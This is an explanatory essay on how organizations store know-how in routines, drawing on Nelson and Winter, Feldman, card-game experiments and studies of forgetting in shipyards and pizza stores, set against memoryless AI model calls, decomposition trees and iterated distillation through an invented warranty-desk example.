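# Organizational routines and iterated distillation as stores of learned know-how

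## Why memoryless calls raise a question about know-how

An organizational routine is a regular pattern of coordinated activity, such as the way a hospital ward hands over its patients at the end of a shift. In 1982 the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that firms keep much of their know-how in routines, which would explain how a firm can replace most of its staff over a decade and still make the same product. In distillation, a slow process produces answers, for instance by running a model many times on the parts of one problem, and developers then train a new AI model to give such answers directly. In iterated distillation, they repeat this, using each new model inside the slow process that trains the next one.

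Routines and distilled models both store something that took effort to work out, so that it outlasts the worker or the model run that worked it out. The similarity matters in practice because people get better at a job by doing it, while AI models, as companies now use them, mostly do not. Developers already have a remedy if distillation gives a model what experience gives an employee, but not if it only copies finished answers. Judging which is closer to the truth requires first looking at what happens when a model runs once.

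### What a call leaves behind

A language model consists of many simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that controls how strongly activity in one unit affects the other. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that these numbers start out random and that training adjusts them until the model turns its inputs into useful outputs. After training, the weights stay fixed during ordinary use.

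A call is one run of a model on one input, ending in one output. The context is the text the model has in front of it during the call: the instructions, any documents, and the conversation so far. Some models accept contexts of one to two million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and Transformer puts two million at about 25 novels. Models also use the context well. Given a company's price list, for example, a model can quote from it correctly without having been trained on it. But the list affects only that call, which leaves the model's weights unchanged.

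Chat assistants often bring up things a user mentioned weeks ago, even though each call is memoryless, because the surrounding software keeps facts about the user in a separate database and copies some of them into the context of a later call. Telling the assistant that it did well does not change the model's weights. Mint's October 2026 opinion piece *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* describes the same practice, in which developers freeze the weights at release and nothing the model processes afterwards becomes part of it.

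A stateless call keeps nothing from earlier calls except what its input contains. A call can still affect later ones if a person or program writes something from it into a later context, or if a developer trains it into the weights.

### Trees of calls

Much work is too big for one call, so engineers split it into a decomposition tree. Each subtask goes to a separate call, which may split it further. The number of calls grows quickly. If every call splits its task in three, four levels of splitting add 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 calls to the first one.

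Iterated amplification, an AI safety proposal by the researcher Paul Christiano, is built around this kind of tree. It starts with an overseer, who is a human or later a model that imitates one, and who splits a question and combines the answers. In amplification, the overseer answers with the help of several calls to the current model. Together they can do more than the overseer could alone, and because each small decision is still one that a person like her would make, proponents hope the larger system keeps her aims. Distillation then trains the next model to reproduce what the larger system does, and the cycle repeats.

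Christiano also described an ideal version with no limit on size. Its name is HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", and the abbreviation contains itself on purpose. Imagine a person H who receives a question q, has a limited time to answer it, and may pass subquestions to perfect copies of herself, each of whom may do the same. In symbols,

HCH(q) = H(q, HCH),

that is, the answer is whatever H would say if she could consult the very system under definition. Every copy begins in the same state, deals with one question and is gone. Everyone in HCH is in a sense on her first day. She brings what she knew before the process began, and of what the process has turned up since she has only what arrives with her question or comes back from her helpers.

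### The employee in her sixth month

Human employees, unlike memoryless model calls, learn from experience, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) built an influential argument on this difference. By his estimate, he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show by tidying transcripts, choosing clips and drafting essays with him. He rated the results five out of ten. His human editors became very good at comparable work by noticing small things for themselves, such as what the audience responded to and which habits slowed them down. Patel argues that this capacity makes people useful to employers more than raw intelligence does. Machine-learning researchers call it continual learning, which means acquiring new skills or facts after the initial training without losing old ones.

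Patel grants that models do something like it within a session. When he drafted an essay with one, its first suggestions were bad, but they improved after he rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result. The improvement was lost when the session ended. He thinks written instructions are a poor substitute, and compares them to teaching the saxophone through notes. A student tries to play, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never held a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play. However carefully the teacher revises the notes, no student in this sequence learns to play. Patel also gives an example from the coding tool Claude Code, which condensed long sessions into summaries. After a summary, it would often undo an optimization they had worked out together, because the summary omitted the reason for it.

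Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that training a model separately for each small task specific to a workplace would cost more than it saved. He recounts a dinner at which a biologist described part of her work, looking at slides and deciding whether a dot is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only resembles one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that one could easily train for it. Patel thinks the reply misses why workers are useful. The slides' appearance depends on how that laboratory prepares them, and the next small task is also specific to the laboratory. A person picks up such things from a few remarks and some practice.

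Some researchers don't accept the argument. In a reply to the 2025 essay, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed that people on the job mostly notice when something went well or badly and adjust, and that reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, could do the same for a model. He thinks current models fall short in degree, because they judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example. He also guessed that something other than learning holds models back in most useful tasks. Nathan Lambert, a researcher quoted in Transformer, goes further and expects that building larger systems will be enough to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

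One version of that hope is that a model might fit six months of work into its context, so that nobody would need to change the weights. Patel takes this version most seriously in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, since people often say that a new employee does not repay her cost for at least six months. Part of his answer concerns the amount of memory required. Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, builds up about 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token of context. A million tokens, which is about an hour of video, would therefore need some 320 gigabytes for a single user. The weights are far more compact. Their total size divided by the amount of training text is 0.075 bits per token, about 35 million times less than the working memory uses.

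The figures describe one model, and Patel himself says that engineers have working methods for shrinking the memory. His other reason is that compression helps people to generalize, and he cites people with near-total recall who he says struggle with abstractions. This reason is weaker, because a model with a long context still has its compressed weights. But a trade-off remains that matters for everything to do with distillation. A model can pick up a lesson from a single example in its context, but context is bulky and temporary. Training stores lessons more lastingly in the weights, but it needs a great many examples to change them. Developers who do update a model continually from live use get around this by teaching it only one thing. The Tab model in the code editor Cursor learns which suggested edits programmers accept, using over 400 million requests a day, and it learns the same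 thing for all programmers.

In 2025, Patel put even odds on a model learning any white-collar job as readily as a person by 2032. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps much sooner, because he expects AI to automate AI research itself. He still complains that models don't learn on the job as people do. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) writes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems and yet "it can't be my video editor". His evidence for how much this matters to employers is weak, since it comes mostly from his own experience with a handful of tasks. It is more certain that a model whose weights stay fixed is no more skilled after six months on a job than when it started, apart from what it can read in any notes.

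### A misprinted part number

In an invented case, a company that sells garden pumps has a warranty desk with four clerks. When a customer returns a broken pump, a clerk reads the part number off the failed valve, looks up the part's age and whether the warranty still covers it, and pays or refuses the claim. A fault in one supplier's label template swaps the last two digits, so valve 4718 leaves the factory marked 4781. That number also belongs to an older valve whose warranty ran out years ago, so the desk refuses claims it should pay.

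For some weeks nobody notices. Then a customer appeals and encloses a receipt, and the clerk handling the appeal sees that the valve in her hand does not match the drawing of 4781. She blames a warehouse mix-up. She gets another case in the third month and one more in the fourth, all from the same supplier, so she starts checking the drawing whenever that supplier's name comes up. She mentions this over lunch, and by the sixth month the whole desk does the same. Nobody has written the practice down, and a clerk who joins in the seventh month learns it from the colleague at the next table.

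A tree of stateless calls could do the same work. The top call receives a claim and splits it among three others: one reads the part number from a photograph, one looks up the part and its cover, and one compares the customer's description of the fault with the warranty terms. The top call combines their answers and refuses the claim, as the clerks did at first. The customer appeals, and this time the input includes the receipt and the drawing. A capable model may well work out from these that the label is wrong, and the company pays. But when a claim arrives for the next valve from that supplier, the model has the same weights and a fresh context, so the tree has to solve the puzzle from scratch, however many times it has solved it before.

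The clerk drew the lesson from several cases taken together. In the tree, each call has only one claim or a piece of one in its context, and one claim is not enough to tell whether the supplier has a faulty template or somebody made a slip once. Even if every appeal ends correctly, the general lesson that this supplier swaps digits might therefore never appear in any output. For it to appear, somebody would have to give a single call a batch of past claims.

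### Where the lesson could stay

The company could write a note about the supplier and paste it into every later call, and this is often sensible. But the saxophone example suggests that notes will not work for every kind of know-how. The lesson might also be kept in two other places.

At the human desk, the know-how stays in a routine. Clerks look at the drawing when they handle certain claims, they expect one another to do so, and newcomers learn the practice by working beside them. If Nelson and Winter are right, the practice can continue after the clerk who started it has left, and even after everyone has forgotten the reason for it.

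For the tree, the corresponding store is the weights of the next model. A developer collects what the trees produced, including appeals, and trains a new model to give the same results in one call, so that it gives 4718 for a valve marked 4781 from this supplier. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* reports a similar suggestion by the researcher Beren Millidge, in which AI agents do different jobs and a central model then absorbs what they learned through distillation in batches.

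Any comparison between these stores has to answer three questions:

- **What gets in?** The clerk learned from an appeal, a receipt and a valve that looked wrong, over several months. Distillation has only the material that somebody collects for it, and if no tree ever put the general lesson into words, it is unclear how much of the lesson the new model could acquire.
- **What survives replacement?** Two of the four clerks might resign in the same month. The company might also switch to a better model from another developer, whose weights have never had anything to do with garden pumps.
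- **Does learning continue afterwards?** Suppose that in the tenth month a different supplier begins to print the day and the month of manufacture in the wrong order. A clerk who caught the first misprint is well placed to catch this one, whereas a model with the first correction in its weights may be no better prepared for it than its predecessor was.

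## How a routine stores know-how

A clerk who joins the warranty desk in the seventh month checks drawings because the colleague beside her does. Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, spend two chapters explaining how practices like this can hold a firm's know-how. They were arguing against textbook economics. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, describes the textbook firm as acting like one rational person with the same preferences. In this view, a firm's abilities are a list of options from which it picks the best. Nelson and Winter thought that a firm can mostly do only what its people have practiced doing together, so they had to explain what this practice consists of and where the firm keeps it. They began with individual skills, which they regard as the counterpart of an organization's routines.

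### One person's skill

Here, a skill means the ability to carry out a smooth sequence of actions that usually achieves its purpose in the person's usual setting. Serving a tennis ball is a skill, and so is judging which applicant to hire. A skill is like a computer program in that completing one step triggers the next. A practiced typist types "through" in one burst but slows down for "hguorht", which has the same letters, because she has learned them in a particular order.

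Much of the knowledge behind a skill is tacit, meaning that a person can use it but cannot fully put it into words. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote, "We know more than we can tell". In his example, swimmers stay afloat mainly by keeping more air in their lungs than usual, but most don't know they do this. A swimming teacher may not know it either, but can still help a pupil by noticing when she happens to do better and encouraging her.

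Nelson and Winter give several reasons why skills are hard to put into words. Some performances are too fast for instruction, so a coach can advise a tennis player before a serve and criticize it afterwards, but cannot talk her through it. People also rely on conditions they have never noticed, such as the lighting or the air pressure, so they cannot list them and may not know how to adjust when one changes. And a description that tries to include every detail tends to become incoherent, because words come one after another, while what matters is how the details relate to each other.

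How tacit a skill is also depends on how hard people try to explain it. In emergencies, people on the ground have used a radio to talk someone without a pilot's skills through landing a small plane. Nelson and Winter conclude that whether a piece of know-how is worth the effort of writing down matters more than whether anyone could write it down in principle. At the warranty desk, someone could easily write down the rule to check the drawing for one supplier's valves, but it would be much harder to write down how an experienced clerk sees that a valve looks wrong.

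Skilled people also make many choices without noticing them. An experienced driver keeps to the road while thinking about something else, whereas a learner has to do it deliberately. This frees the driver's attention, but habit can also lead him to make the wrong choice. On a Saturday morning he may set out for the hardware store and find himself on the ramp he takes to work. For an American driving in England for the first time, habit is more dangerous, because his trained responses fit the other side of the road. Nelson and Winter describe this as a tradeoff between capability and deliberate choice, and they think it is worse for organizations, which have no single brain to take over when habit fails.

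### A chain of messages

Each member of an organization has a repertoire, the set of things she could do in suitable surroundings. To know her job, she must also know which of them to do and when. She learns this from messages. Nelson and Winter use the word broadly, to cover a manager's order, a whistle, a gauge reading, the clock at the start of the day, or a half-built car arriving at a worker's place on the assembly line.

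At the warranty desk, a returned valve arrives with the supplier's name on its label. The clerk takes the name to mean that the number may be wrong, so she chooses, from the things she knows how to do, to compare the valve with the drawing. She then writes the correct number on the claim and puts it in her colleague's tray. The claim serves as a message to the colleague, who reads the entry as a request to pay. Paying produces a letter to the customer and a record in the accounts, and other people respond to these in turn, without anyone directing the whole sequence.

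The chain depends mostly on people interpreting messages correctly. A new employee can already tell the time, but she does not know what people in this office do at ten o'clock on the last working day of the month. She speaks English, but every workplace has its own dialect, including its own names for products and customers and its own sense of how soon "promptly" is. This is why Nelson and Winter say that a firm can have all the ingredients and the recipe and still be unable to make the product. The calls in a decomposition tree also pass messages, but a stateless call has no shared history with the call that sent its input.

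### Remembering by doing

Nelson and Winter claim that organizations remember mainly by doing. They consider a firm in which each week is much like the last. Production can continue as long as each member still knows her own job, and she keeps that knowledge fresh by doing it. She doesn't need to know anything about anyone else's job, and nobody needs to be able to describe the whole. The firm's know-how can therefore far exceed what one person could remember or any chief engineer could direct.

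Storing know-how like this is also cheap. Someone has to take time away from production to write a manual and keep it up to date, but practice costs almost nothing extra because people get it while making the product. Nelson and Winter accept that firms keep records and that the records matter, but they think this difference in cost makes practice the main form of storage even for many things a firm could write down. Once a routine is running, the people who perform it may need the blueprints only to find out what went wrong when it breaks down.

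The drawback is that a firm loses know-how it does not use. A lathe operator may once have been a short-order cook, and he may once have made parts for a product the firm dropped three years ago. Ordinary production exercises neither skill, and his colleagues may not know he has them. This matters when a firm needs many different responses to rare events. A skill that someone uses briefly every year or two gets rusty, and if one member fails to do her part, the others face a situation for which they have no routine. Drills help, but they cost money, and they give poorer practice because everyone knows they are drills. If the valve supplier got its labels right for two years, the clerks might go on fetching the drawing every time, but they would get no practice in spotting a valve that does not match it.

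### Where the memory lies

People often summarize the theory as saying that routines outlive the workers who carry them out. Some later writers, including Barbara Levitt and James March, go further and describe routines as independent of the individuals who perform them. Nelson and Winter, more cautiously, locate the information primarily in the members' memories and see "substantial truth" in the view that an organization's knowledge is reducible to what its members know.

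They then explain that this view leaves out the files, manuals and computer records that support people's memories, which the firm maintains as part of its ordinary work. It also leaves out equipment and buildings, which matter because people learn their jobs among particular machines in particular places. A fire can therefore destroy information along with property, because workers may remember everything they knew but be unable to use much of it.

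Nelson and Winter give most weight to what members know of each other's signals. On a building site, a worker on the ground gives a hand signal for "down a little more" and the crane operator lowers the hook. Each person holds half of this know-how, and neither half is useful without the other. People acquire this kind of knowledge by working together. For this reason, Nelson and Winter suggest that a company with many widely separated sites may keep its memory mainly within each site.

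A simple calculation, which is not in the book, shows how the timing of departures affects the warranty desk. Four clerks form six pairs, each with its own understandings about who does what and what a raised eyebrow means. If one clerk leaves, three pairs remain, and the newcomer can learn from three people who still work together as before. If two leave in the same month, only one pair remains. If the same two leave a year apart, the desk loses just as many people but may keep most of the practice. A routine can therefore outlive all the workers who began it if they leave gradually, though it always needs some workers to carry it on.

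### Routine as truce

People who know what to do may not want to do it, so Nelson and Winter also describe a routine as a truce between people with different interests. For example, the official working day may run from nine to five, but little gets done before half past nine or after a quarter to five. Everyone knows this and plans around it, so the work still gets done much as usual. Supervision is part of the truce. Some shop assistants would ignore customers if the manager never looked in, but the manager's regular checks keep the problem small.

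Nobody writes down all the terms of such a truce. They come from how people settled past disputes, and everyone watches for signs that somebody wants to reopen them. A sensible proposal can therefore look like an attack. Suppose a warranty clerk suggests that the warehouse compare every incoming valve with its drawing. This might save the company money, but the warehouse staff may think the warranty desk wants to give them its work and blame them for its mistakes, so the clerk may drop the idea to keep the peace. Nelson and Winter think fear of breaking the truce is a powerful reason why firms keep to their routines even when an outsider can see an easy improvement.

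A routine therefore stores other habits along with know-how. The clerk in her seventh month learns how to check a valve, but also how many claims a day her colleagues consider reasonable and which requests from other departments they ignore. Newcomers learn these habits in the same way as the useful ones.

### When someone leaves

Workers and machines differ and change over time, so a firm has to keep fitting new ones into the existing routine. It looks for recruits who suit the routine, trains them, and watches for those who do the work badly. It changes the routine to suit the available workers only as a last resort. Nelson and Winter call all this control. Control is hardest when a worker leaves, and the damage depends on who else has that worker's knowledge.

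A firm sometimes loses little know-how when someone leaves. If the only person who can run a certain machine resigns, the firm may be able to hire someone else who can run it, or her supervisor may already know everything she knew. The loss is serious when she alone had knowledge that was both important and specific to the firm. She might have known what to do when one old machine vibrated too much, or the first names and hobbies of the most important customers. She might also have had a feel for which of the day's urgent requests really were urgent, without being able to explain how she knew.

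If such a person leaves without warning, the routine breaks. Her successor has to work out the job almost from scratch, using whatever papers she left and whatever coworkers in adjacent roles can tell him or her. Those coworkers may use the opportunity to redefine the job in their own favor. Something like the old routine eventually returns, but it is unlikely to be a close copy. Nelson and Winter describe this change as a mutation of the routine.

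The term "mutation" comes from biology, where random changes to a complicated organism usually do harm. A new employee's changes to a routine are not random, because she is trying to do the job well. But a change that looks like an improvement to her may cause trouble elsewhere, and nobody in a large firm understands the whole well enough to be sure it won't. Established firms therefore tend to resist even changes that look desirable.

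When a firm knows in advance that an employee is leaving, it can ask her to train a successor. How well this works depends on how much of her knowledge is tacit, whether she wants to pass it on, and whether the training period is typical of the job. For example, if no misprinted labels come in during the month a new warranty clerk is being trained, he will not see his teacher catch one.

Nelson and Winter do not say how often each kind of departure occurs. They rely largely on everyday observation and introspection for individual skill, and they support their account of organizations mostly with examples. Their argument makes it plausible that know-how survives some departures and not others, but only later measurements of staff turnover can show how much survives in practice.

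### Copying a working plant

The same account explains how know-how spreads to a new place. In the economic theory that Nelson and Winter criticize, a firm that doubles all its inputs exactly doubles its output. They quote the economist F. H. Hahn, who says that two identical entrepreneurs with identical plants and workers will together produce twice as much as one. Nelson and Winter accept the arithmetic but doubt that two real plants are ever close to identical in this sense. Polanyi reports seeing a new machine for blowing light bulbs in Hungary that failed for a whole year to produce one flawless bulb, while an identical machine was working in Germany.

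When a firm sets up a new plant, the working plant it already has helps it most. Nelson and Winter call the existing plant a template and describe a way to copy it that needs no central file and nobody who understands the whole. For each job that involves knowledge found nowhere else, the firm finds someone to do it at the new plant. That person watches the worker who does the job now, or is trained by them. Or the experienced worker moves to the new plant and leaves a successor behind. If the firm copies each job accurately enough, the jobs will fit together in the new plant because they fitted together in the old one.

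A few experienced workers from the old plant may save everyone at the new one months of mistakes, and the old plant can spare them without much trouble because it deals with absences all the time. But some workers have skills that took years to acquire, and others do their work well but teach it badly. Some do not want to reveal how easy their job is or which shortcuts they take. A personnel department also cannot easily find a group of strangers who will settle into the same truce. So the copy differs from the original, which is acceptable as long as it works about as well.

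Copying is harder for a competitor because it has no access to the template, so it cannot check how the original plant handles a problem when its own copy goes wrong. The competitor may try to hire the people the original firm would have sent to a new plant of its own. Nelson and Winter assume in their mathematical models that a firm can copy its own routines perfectly. They admit that this is a simplification, and later studies of firms that tried to copy plants offer evidence on how accurate it is.

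### How far the idea stretches

Nelson and Winter mean their account for large organizations that provide visibly the same thing for a long time, such as a maker of hand tools or a school that teaches second graders. They say that research laboratories and consulting firms do not fit it neatly, because the main business of such organizations is to produce or manage change.

They do try to treat part of this work as routine. An operations researcher, whose job is to improve a firm's decisions by mathematical methods, will usually respond to a problem by building a model. A mechanical engineer will look for something to mechanize. One can often predict how such people will search, but not what they will find. People also find problems worth solving while following ordinary routines. In one of the book's examples, a repairman comes to fix a machine and mentions that this fault has become common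 since the supplier began using aluminum in the part. The firm might respond by changing how it runs the machine, or by buying a different kind. The warranty clerk likewise made her discovery while handling appeals in the usual way.

The extension broadens the word "routine", which makes it harder to say what would count against the theory. The word now covers the clerks' habit of checking drawings, and perhaps also the way one of them came to start it.

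### The missing individual

Felin and Foss (2004), in *Organizational Routines*, make this complaint and add a more basic one. They argue that Nelson and Winter get from the individual to the organization by metaphor, treating routines as an organization's skills without showing how people with their own aims and abilities come to produce them. Earlier theorists such as Herbert Simon had started from individuals' decisions and treated operating procedures largely as rules that somebody designed. Felin and Foss think later researchers gave up this starting point and were left with a concept they could neither define clearly nor measure.

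Felin and Foss also propose a rival explanation for why firms differ. Talented scientists look for the best laboratories, so a laboratory may stay good for decades because good people keep applying, whatever its routines. They compare this with research on schools, where early studies attributed differences in learning to the schools and later studies traced them mostly to the pupils' own abilities. On this view, it matters a great deal who leaves a firm, and a firm can acquire a capability by hiring a few of the right people.

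Some of the criticism does not fit the 1982 book. Its chapter on organizations puts most of an organization's memory in individuals' heads and describes what happens when a firm loses the only person who knows something, yet Felin and Foss list Nelson and Winter among those who consider routines independent of individuals. The book also does not treat workers as interchangeable, since its discussion of control begins from their differences. These criticisms apply better to some of the strategy research that built on the book.

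The criticism about origins is stronger. Nelson and Winter mostly describe routines that are already running and say much less about how people first arrive at them. Winter has conceded this gap. In a 2002 article with Maurizio Zollo, he wrote that he knew of no straightforward attempt to explain how routines arise, and a year later he said that their origin deserved "vastly more attention".

Nelson and Winter defended the foundations of their theory in a 2002 article that Felin and Foss quote. They wanted their assumptions to agree with the evidence on how people and organizations learn, and did not think they needed to derive routines from rational choice. They could cite brain research that had found a separate kind of memory for skills in individuals, but they had much less evidence about groups, mainly an experiment in which teams that had learned one version of a card game were slow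 to adapt to another. Felin and Foss seem right to reply that it is unclear what this implies for firms.

Abel, Felin and Foss (2007), in *Building Micro-foundations for the Routines, Capabilities, and Performance Links*, make a milder version of the objection. They accept "routine" as useful shorthand for complicated patterns of individual action, but insist that a full explanation must eventually describe the individuals, partly because a manager who wants to change a routine has to do it through people, for example by hiring differently or changing how she pays them. Little in the 1982 account conflicts with this. The crane signal is a fact about two people, and one can state it without mentioning an organization. But a list of what each worker knows would leave out that the two share a signal, and the shorthand is useful because it includes such links. The rival explanation about talent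 remains open, because a firm that attracts similar people every year can look from outside like one that stores know-how in its routines.

### Routines that change in use

Other critics doubt that routines are as stable as Nelson and Winter suggest. For *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change*, Feldman (2000) spent about 1,750 hours over four years with the student housing department of a large American university. She wanted to find out why routines do not change, so she chose ones that the staff repeated every year, which she thought were the least likely to change. Most of them changed substantially during the study.

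One routine was the inspection of students' rooms for damage at the end of the year. The managers of the residence halls were unhappy with it because parents paid for the damage so readily that the students never had to face what they had done. The managers considered it part of their job to teach students responsibility. One manager began to record the state of each room with its residents in the autumn and go through the list with them before they left. By the end of the study, every hall did the same.

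The move-in routine changed more than once. Some 10,000 students used to arrive over three days, causing terrible traffic jams. A central administrator arranged one-way streets with the police and gave each car thirty minutes to unload. Once this worked, the staff noticed that carpet sellers were blocking the entrances and found them another place. Then the athletic department scheduled a home football game for the Saturday on which students were due to arrive, and the staff had to change the dates. Feldman concludes that routines can change from within, as people see the results of their actions and adjust, either because the results disappointed them or because they showed them something new to try.

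Feldman, Pentland and colleagues (2021), in *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, trace how routine dynamics became a research program. In 2003 Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland distinguished two aspects of a routine. The ostensive aspect is the general pattern people have in mind when they say "this is how we hire". The performative aspect is what particular people do on a particular occasion. People use the pattern to guide their actions, and those actions can alter the pattern. Feldman and colleagues therefore see stability and change in routines as producing each other.

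Nelson and Winter have a partial answer. They say that people following a routine don't do exactly the same thing every time, because they respond to signals that vary. They also expect trouble with a routine to lead to new routines. Much also stayed the same in the housing department. Its hiring routine changed from separate applications at each hall to central screening, but staff still collected applications, interviewed people and sent out offers. One central administrator deliberately redesigned this routine, and another redesigned the routine for moving in. Nelson and Winter would call both changes innovations. The change in hiring even caused conflict, as one would expect from their idea of a truce. Administrators liked the more uniform recruits that central screening produced, but many hall managers wanted a mixed team to match a mixed group of residents.

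The housing staff thought a good deal about their routines, which fits less well with the picture of people following a routine almost without thinking. But Feldman chose routines that people performed once a year and that left them room for judgment. If skills rust without practice, such work should be among the least automatic in an organization. Her study is good evidence that annual routines change from within, but weaker evidence that the same is true of work people repeat fifty times a day.

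The warranty desk has some of both. Its clerks handle most claims out of habit, but the clerk who began checking drawings was handling appeals and could see the results of earlier decisions. She could change the practice because she carried it out herself, and the change lasted because her colleagues were willing to copy her.

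## Evidence on what organizations keep when people leave

The university's housing staff changed their routines while using them, and colleagues were there to copy each change. Conditions are often less favorable, as when a firm stops making a product for months or a crew of new workers takes over. Researchers have tried to measure how much know-how is left afterwards, but they rarely observe the routine itself. In *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change* (2005), Becker, Lazaric and colleagues, including Nelson and Winter, complained that research on routines had progressed slowly over more than two decades, partly because a routine mixes equipment, social habits and people's motives. Most researchers have therefore measured something simpler, such as hours per ship or defects per car, and inferred the know-how from it.

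### A routine for two

Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan came closer to watching a routine form. For *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory* (1994), they invented a card game and had pairs of people play dozens of hands. The players may not talk to each other. Each player has to discover her own subgoals and fit her moves to her partner's, according to *Target the two* by CEEL, an experimental economics laboratory at the University of Trento that repeated the experiment in 1993.

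The game uses the two, three and four of hearts and clubs. Each player holds one card, another lies in a target space, and the rest lie on the table. The pair finishes a hand by getting the two of hearts into the target space. One player may swap her card with the target card only if the colors match, and the other only if the numbers match.

Suppose the four of clubs is in the target space. The number player can replace it with the four of hearts, which the color player can then replace with the two of hearts. Or the color player can first put down the two of clubs, and the number player can follow with the two of hearts. Either sequence works only if both partners follow it, and neither can tell the other which one she has in mind.

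With practice, the pairs developed interlocking patterns of moves that had the main features of an organizational routine. Cohen and Bacdayan argue that each player kept her part in procedural memory, the largely automatic and wordless memory for how to do things. Such memory tends to fade slowly but transfers poorly to a changed task. To test this, they had pairs play a second session, some after a delay and some with a changed goal. Pairs kept much of their skill over the delay but were slow to adapt to the changed goal, as this account predicts.

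Egidi (1994), in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*, repeated the experiment with many pairs. Egidi and Narduzzo, in *The emergence of path-dependent behaviors in cooperative contexts*, then used the game to study how early experience shapes later choices. Two groups practiced on different hands, each set favoring one of the two sequences, and then both groups played the same hands. Players tended to keep to the sequence they had practiced, even when the other would have been quicker.

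The experiments support the view that a routine can consist of separate memories that fit together, such as those of a crane operator and the worker who signals to him. If so, a pair should lose part of its routine when one member leaves. The researchers tested delays and changed tasks, but they did not replace a partner. The pairs were also strangers playing cards, without the manuals, supervisors or experienced colleagues that can help a newcomer in an organization.

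### Measuring a stock of know-how

In a factory, researchers cannot see who remembers what, but they can often get records of output and working hours. In many industries, the hours needed to make one unit fall by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Economists call this a learning curve. In its usual form, a unit from ten years ago counts as much as one from last week, so the firm cannot forget anything. To allow for forgetting, researchers replace total output with a stock of knowledge K that can shrink:

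K(t) = r K(t−1) + output(t).

t is the current period, usually a month, and r is the share of last period's stock that the firm still has. If r is 1, K is the total output so far. If r is 0.9, ten units made last month count as nine this month and 8.1 next month. Researchers look for the value of r that best explains how hours per unit rose and fell.

Small monthly losses of know-how add up quickly. If a firm keeps a fraction r of its stock each month, then after a year without production it has r¹² of the stock left. That is 89% if r is 0.99, 54% if r is 0.95, 28% if r is 0.90, and 3% if r is 0.75.

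The formula also implies a limit on what a firm can learn at a steady pace of work. If output is the same every month, K rises toward output/(1−r), the level at which the monthly loss equals the monthly gain. With an r of 0.75, that limit is four months' worth of output, so a firm with ten years of experience is hardly better than one with a single year. With an r of 0.96, it is 25 months' worth.

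Suppose that each doubling of K cuts the hours per unit by 20%, and that a firm stops production for three months. If r is 0.75, the firm will need about 32% more hours per unit when it restarts, but if r is 0.96, it will need only about 4% more.

### Ships, airliners and pizzas

The best-known test uses the Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships that the United States built in the Second World War. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1999) reports that 16 shipyards delivered 2,699 of them in four years, by far the largest production run of any class of ship. Because so many yards made nearly the same product, researchers can compare how their productivity changed.

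Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, concluded that the yards lost knowledge very quickly. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post that quotes the researcher César Hidalgo, gives their estimate as a loss of 15% to 25% a month, which would leave a yard that stopped production with between 3% and 14% of its knowledge after a year. Argote and colleagues also found that the arrival and departure of workers had no significant effect on productivity, so there was no sign that any loss of knowledge happened because people left.

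Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined the question using records from the National Archives and found much less forgetting. The records let him account for changes in what the yards were building, since a yard that moved some workers to another type of ship might seem to have become worse at building Liberty ships. According to Hidalgo, Thompson estimated a loss of 3% to 6% a month, enough for an idle yard to lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is true at 6%, but at 3% it would take nearly two years. Thompson writes that the rate "may well be zero".

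In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) studied the Lockheed L-1011, a wide-bodied airliner of which Lockheed built about 250. When demand fell in the 1970s, Lockheed cut production, and the labor needed for each plane rose again. The usual learning curve cannot explain this rise, because it predicts that labor per plane falls as cumulative output grows. Benkard estimated that Lockheed kept about 96% of its stock of experience each month, or 61% over a year. He also found that experience with one version of the plane carried over only partly to the next.

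The fastest forgetting was found in pizza stores. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, followed 36 stores with ten different owners. Costs per pizza fell with experience, and stores learned from others with the same owner but not from the rest. The stores kept about 83% of their know-how each week, which leaves about 47% after four weeks.

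| Study | Share kept | Share left after a year without production |
|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, Liberty ships | 75–85% a month | 3–14% |
| Thompson, Liberty ships | 94–97% a month in Hidalgo's account, perhaps 100% | 48–69%, perhaps 100% |
| Benkard, L-1011 | 96% a month | 61% |
| Darr and colleagues, pizza stores | 83% a week | less than 0.01% |

The last figure should not be taken literally, since a pizza store that closed for a year could still make pizza when it reopened. The formula applies one rate to all of a workplace's knowledge, but some of that knowledge, such as who is quickest at the oven on a busy Friday, may be out of date within weeks, and some may last for years.

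Argote and Darr later described a discovery that lasted in the pizza stores. When staff spread pepperoni evenly on a new deep-dish pizza, it slid into a clump in the oven. A manager found that slices laid out like the spokes of a wheel ended up evenly spread. Other stores copied the pattern, and a new worker could learn it in a minute without having met the manager. A store could therefore keep his discovery even after losing much of its measured stock of knowledge.

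### Why the estimates differ

Some of the differences are probably real, since assembling an airliner and running a pizza store are different kinds of work, and fast-food workers change jobs often. But these factors cannot explain why the results of two studies of the same wartime shipyards differ so much.

A more likely reason is that when r is low, the formula gives old output little weight, so K mostly measures how busy a workplace has been lately. Busy workplaces can be more productive for reasons unrelated to memory, such as spending less time waiting for materials and spreading the work of supervisors and maintenance staff over more units. Productivity then falls when output falls, and a researcher who leaves these factors out may estimate a low r and mistake the drop for forgetting.

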